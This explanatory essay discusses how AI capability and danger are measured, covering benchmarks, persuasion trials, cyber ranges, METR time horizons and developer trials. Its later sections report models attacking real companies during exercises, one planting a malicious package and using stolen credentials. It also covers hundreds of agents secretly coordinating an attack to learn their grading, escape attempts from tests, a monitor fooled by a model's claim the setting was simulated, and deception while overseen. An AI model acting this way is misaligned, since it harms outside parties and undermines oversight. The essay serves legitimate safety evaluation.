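Suppose a model has to read two bars on a chart and subtract one value from the other. It might get the subtraction right 60% of the time unaided, 95% of the time when given correct readings and 20% of the time when given false ones. The jump from 60% to 95% would show that most of its errors began with reading the chart. Each score measures the model's potential from a different starting state, and an engineer can learn more from the separate scores than from their average. But supplying the earlier answers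 rules out only errors in the prerequisites that the experimenter has listed. If the model also misunderstands the chart's units and nobody has listed units as a prerequisite, that error will still look like poor subtraction.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A model's percentage score on a test depends on the questions as well as on the model. If a model answers 90% of level 2 questions correctly, 50% of level 3 and 10% of level 4, it will score 70% on a test split evenly between levels 2 and 3, and 30% on one split evenly between levels 3 and 4. If ability is defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, its ability is 3 on both tests.

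Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply this idea to many abilities at once. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which borrows the method, the language model GPT-4o rates each question's demands from 0 to 5 on each scale. Each tested model's results then give its ability on the same scales.

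The ratings come from written rubrics, so a question's difficulty doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Many older methods estimate difficulty from how a group performed, so the same question can look easier when the group is stronger. An extra rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so success on those is weaker evidence of ability.

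Zhou and colleagues tested the scales on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a predictor to estimate, from a question's demand ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. It outperformed predictors that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that were new to it. New tasks are a demanding test because a score that only reflected the original mix of questions would predict poorly when the mix changed.

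This design comes closest to encapsulation of those described here. But it produces a profile of abilities, so two models may each lead on some scales, and choosing an overall winner requires weighting the scales, as it did for the courtier and the farmer. The ratings also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and they describe the demands of a question, not the money, access or opponents a model might have when it acts.

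### Persuasion in conversation and over eight weeks

Circumstances can change a result far more than most differences between tests do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

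| Form of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation ensured that people spent time on the policy, while the covert chatbot could address it only when the subject came up. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of how much argument people received. It does show that a large effect in a conversation arranged by researchers is a poor predictor of the effect in everyday use.

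Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. If one user in 50 had such a conversation and nobody else changed their mind, the average shift would be about 0.4 points. The 21-point figure is still useful for estimating the effect on people who agree to talk, but a forecast for the whole population has to include how often people agree.

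*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems reliably persuaded more effectively than experts, including world championship debaters. The experts had researched their issues in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

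When the experimenters then limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could tie with it. Much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. A comparison of how well people and machines choose their arguments should impose this limit, since it removes the advantage of speed. But an AI that talks to voters or donors has no such limit, so a forecast of its influence should include that advantage. The same choice arose over Armstrong's internet-wide search.

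### Breaking into a simulated company

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, with results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to compromise without human help. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

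*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A score based only on whether the models got in would be the same for both, despite the large difference in time and cost.

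The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so with 95% confidence its true success rate in this setting is above about 78%. But the setting differed from a real attack in several ways. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was monitoring the network and responding to intrusions, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models had no login credentials and no internet connection.

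Turning off safeguards removes refusals, which helps reveal the model's capability in the conditional sense. The extra access changes the task, much as the experimenter who supplied correct chart readings removed the first half of that problem. If a model could gain a foothold from outside in only 10% of attempts, its overall success rate would be 10% even if it always succeeded afterwards. Because the tests have no defenders, they don't measure what Armstrong wanted his "opposed" score to measure.

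The computing budget also affects a fixed model's score, as it did with exhaustive search. In tests from April 2026, the AI Security Institute measured how far models got through an easier, 32-step simulated attack as they used more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each model's score is a curve that runs up to 100 million tokens, so no single number of steps describes what the model can complete.

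Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in that test and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, nearly three-quarters as many, but never finished, so it would score zero if only completed attacks counted. Some of the curves are less certain at high token budgets because, for several older models, the institute made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

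### Time horizons and the choice of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's performance across many tasks as a time horizon. It times skilled people doing the tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours, though it may finish them much faster.

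*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A time horizon is a potential score, and the choice of tasks determines its weighting. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is 16 hours. The evaluators then add an equal number of messier tasks of each length, and the model completes 50% and 30% of those. Its success rates on the combined set are 60% at four hours and 40% at 16. If its success rate falls by the same amount with each doubling of task length, its horizon is now eight hours, although the model hasn't changed.

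Horizons also depend on who set the human times. If those people were new to the work and took twice as long as experts would, every horizon based on their times would be twice as long. If the bias is the same for short and long tasks, it doesn't affect a comparison between two models on the same tasks or the rate at which horizons double.

METR has had to change its tasks as models improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. A revised version added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, notes that the new version came with a faster estimate of the trend than METR's previous one, a doubling time of seven months. Comparing trends across versions requires rescoring old models on the new tasks, since otherwise a change in the tasks could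 look like a change in the models.

When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its horizon is hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and many of their human times were estimated rather than measured. A single X7 on Armstrong's scale causes the same problem.

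A long horizon on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may therefore still fail at tasks that would take a person much less time.

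### How far the tests isolate the model

Experimenters can restart a model and observe what it does from each starting state instead of imagining it, which removes the main practical obstacle to potential scores. A model is also easier to pick out than the optimizer in a tree or a Game of Life board, because it is a file with a definite beginning and end. But the file does nothing without software that turns its calculations into text, and it usually needs instructions, tools and filters too. As with Bohr's stick, where the boundary is drawn changes what gets credit for the result. A reasonable convention is to count whatever stays the same in every test as part of the model. A company's hidden instructions would then be part of a product that always includes them, but a user's prompt would not.

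The convention doesn't settle how to compare models. Suppose Model A succeeds 80% of the time with the first prompt and 50% with the second, while Model B succeeds 60% and 90% of the time. If both models get the same prompt, A wins with the first and B wins with the second. The conditional analysis supports comparing each model on its own best prompt, which puts B ahead by 90% to 80%, as long as neither prompt gives away the answer. A company that can't change its existing prompt needs to compare the models on that prompt instead.

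Searching for each model's best conditions also makes the score depend on how well the evaluators search. A success proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, but after a failure, a better prompt or a bigger budget might still work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, might have solved the simulated network with more time or different prompting. Thesis9 reports that the institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Scores can rise without any change to the model, because people get better at using it.

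These designs measure differences better than absolute levels of ability. Changing only the AI's speed and message length shows how much those contribute to its persuasiveness, and running different models on the same network shows which performs better there. The setup error can't by itself explain why GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, if both had the same extra access. But because of the error, the test doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have got in from outside. The institute plans to run separate tests in the next version of the range, one starting outside the network and one starting with a foothold already in place.

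## Field evidence and what it says about danger

Outside a laboratory, an AI model works with whatever access its owners and users have given it, and nobody resets it to a chosen starting state. Any harm comes from what it does with that access. A badly written script with an administrator's password can cut off a water company's supply, which a brilliant model with no connection to the company's computers can't do. This is the main reason for judging danger by realised optimization power.

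Almost anything could be called "potentially dangerous" in a conducive environment, as the June 2012 commenter puts it. A kitchen timer is dangerous if somebody wires it to a bomb. The description is useful only with a list of environments that could realistically arise and a rough estimate of how likely they are. That likelihood depends on passwords, networks and staff.

The first argument for measuring potential is that those circumstances change quickly. Someone can connect a system to the internet by editing one setting, while months may pass between assessments of what the system can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, came out in August and covered February to July. The company may also not notice a change. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter relating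 to chemical and biological weapons.

Capacity isn't fixed either, because companies keep replacing their models. At the rate METR measured, time horizons roughly triple in six months. A potential score may therefore go out of date for the AI a company uses, even if it stays accurate for the model that was tested.

A harmless record may also reflect a lack of opportunity. Suppose an AI agent has completed 1,000 similar tasks without causing harm. If it could have caused serious harm in every one, we can be 95% confident that it does so less than 0.3% of the time. If it had the chance in only ten of them, we can be 95% confident only that it causes serious harm less than about 26% of the time when it can.

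In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a harder version of this, which he calls the King Lear problem. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom, then showed their contempt once they held power. An AI that behaves well while people can modify it or shut it down might behave differently if it could take control from them. This possibility is a reason to care about potential, but also to distrust estimates of it, because nobody can safely put an AI in that position to see what happens.

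### Exercises connected to the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. But a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the real internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies in public use.

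Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised where it was. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

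Once the configuration error occurred, any judgement of danger that relied on the models having no internet access was wrong, even though the models themselves had not changed. This favours measuring potential. Mythos 5 also extended its own access by obtaining an email address, an account and other people's credentials, so even a correct description of its initial access would soon have been out of date.

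Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed three of them in July, described them as closer to operational failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company also wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, for interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

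Some of the evidence came from reruns, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The same kind of configuration error had affected both models, but they responded differently to new information, which the original outcomes alone couldn't have shown.

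The reruns also changed the verdict on the internal research model. Its realised record looks fairly good because it stopped as soon as it recognised the truth, but in most reruns it continued the attack. As with the puzzle-solving machine, one run wasn't enough to tell its usual behaviour from luck.

A separate incident suggests that the configuration error wasn't essential. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

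Anthropic hadn't learned of the danger from tests of potential, though. Its checks before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic has since built simulated scenarios of this kind. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, or tried to leave its test environment during ordinary technical work.

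| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in both scenarios, so it comes out worse than either however the scenarios are weighted. Its comparison with Sonnet 4.6 depends on the weights. In a weighted average of the two percentages, Mythos 5 comes out worse when the hacking exercise gets more than a sixth of the weight, and Sonnet 4.6 comes out worse when it gets less. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst in every scenario, although its chart shows a higher rate of escape attempts for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also warns readers not to put much trust in the exact order.

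These percentages also don't predict how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in practice. In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. A simulation can't fully show what the model would do if it knew everything was real.

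Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the original attacks, which resembles Armstrong's idea of scoring a system while people resist it. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it examined closely. An ordinary user would therefore have had much more trouble producing the same result, which supports judging the finished product in its actual setting.

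A different safeguard, which reviews a model's activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the safeguard flagged about 50%. A defence's strength can depend on the model it monitors, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply the result to every model.

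### Seven hundred agents or one group

The incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, makes it harder to say what a score should describe. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents discovered they could leave one another messages through a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

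The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. One agent became a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. If we score such an agent by success on its own task, helping the group can make it look less powerful.

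Whether agents share information can matter more than how many agents there are. Suppose an attack requires three pieces of information, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each piece. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds all three is about 0.12%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group gets all three is over 99.99%. Testing one agent in isolation would give almost no warning of what the group could do, even if the test measured that agent's abilities perfectly.

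If the other 1,199 agents were counted as part of one agent's environment, that agent's realised score would include the help it received, as the king's score includes his subjects' obedience. Giving each agent full credit for the attack would count the same achievement hundreds of times. Scoring the whole group as a single process avoids both problems, but an engineer couldn't use that score to decide which agents to redesign.

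Whether to score a single agent or a group depends on the decision being made. Someone about to launch ten thousand copies of a model needs an estimate for all the copies together. That estimate has to include the possibility that the copies find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did even though OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved a single agent, so the unit to score was clear.

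Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading carried it out in 38% of runs. That difference is evidence that training affects whether a model will join in. But the models read notes that researchers had prepared instead of working with hundreds of active agents, so the production models' results are weak evidence of what a large group of them would do.

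The attack also shows how a score based on an agent's goals can miss danger. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed a grader would check how they obtained them. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The break-in was therefore unnecessary for a good score, and Yudkowsky's formula might not score the agents any higher for it, even though they had entered Hugging Face's systems.

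The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. Their counts are approximate, and some communication was missing from the data. These limitations matter more for judging individual agents' motives than for establishing that a group formed.

### AI tools and experienced developers

Evidence about useful work can also show how far measured ability carries over to real settings. By early 2025, AI models were solving many of the coding problems in standard tests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was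 randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. The trial measured what the tools achieved in a particular setting by comparing the same developers' work with and without them. Test scores and the developers' impressions were both poor guides to that result.

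These experienced developers already knew their projects well, which made the baseline demanding. The same tools might have helped a newcomer. The result therefore depends on its circumstances as much as a benchmark score does, although these are circumstances in which people actually work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both intervals included zero, and the one for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

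METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

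A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on the tasks they submit and 60% on the tasks they withhold. If they withhold a fifth of their work, the true saving is 20%, twice what the trial would find. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the baseline for a realised score will become harder to observe.

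METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most METR staff on the project judged that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had probably become about twice as fast. The 2025 trial had a very different result, but it also involved different tools, people and work. The 2025 slowdown is a reason not to infer real-world effects directly from benchmarks, but it is no longer a good estimate of what AI contributes.

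### Capability thresholds and incident reports

Companies and governments use both kinds of evidence. AI companies' safety frameworks use potential, setting thresholds by capability so that a company can strengthen its precautions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's framework, for example, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model can cross one of these thresholds without ever having harmed anybody.

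A model can cross a warning threshold without making catastrophe likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can be correct, because a warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it before the danger becomes severe.

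The threshold also has to lead to action. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. They disagreed about what a company should do once it has measured potential, so better measurement wouldn't settle the matter.

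Two American state laws require AI developers to report actual safety incidents as well as publish their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Reports can reveal dangers that a framework's tests didn't cover, such as models attacking real companies during an exercise.

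An incident can be reported only after somebody notices it, so a short reporting deadline is of little use until then. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

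Regulators also learn more from a record of incidents if someone investigates the causes, because the cause of a realised outcome can be evidence about potential ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious cases and how training produced them. If a model broke into a system because training had rewarded it for gaming its tests, it may do similar things elsewhere when it gets the chance.

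### When low risk depends on limited ability

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from goals or behaviour that the company didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the models' training or the company's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

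The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is strong for as long as they stay limited. A model can cause a catastrophe by itself only if it is able to, it tries, and nobody stops it. If there is a 1% chance that it is able to, the total risk can't exceed 1%, even if the model would certainly try and nobody would stop it. An evaluator can set this upper limit without knowing anything about the model's goals.

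If a later model has a 60% chance of being capable, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is at most 60%. The true risk might be tiny, but showing that would require evidence that the model is unlikely to try or that the safeguards are likely to work. Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence weakest on these points. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also led them to think its monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested.

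It is becoming harder to establish that a model's abilities are limited. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to measure the limits of Claude models. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

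By the middle of the year, it was already doubtful that AI agents' lack of ability was enough to prevent smaller dangers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would fall far short of a catastrophe.

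Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that we have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even for the coming months. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training has taught the models to do well on them.

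If models couldn't have caused a catastrophe, years without one provide almost no evidence about how a more capable model would behave. Karnofsky compares the problem to studying human medicine only in mice.
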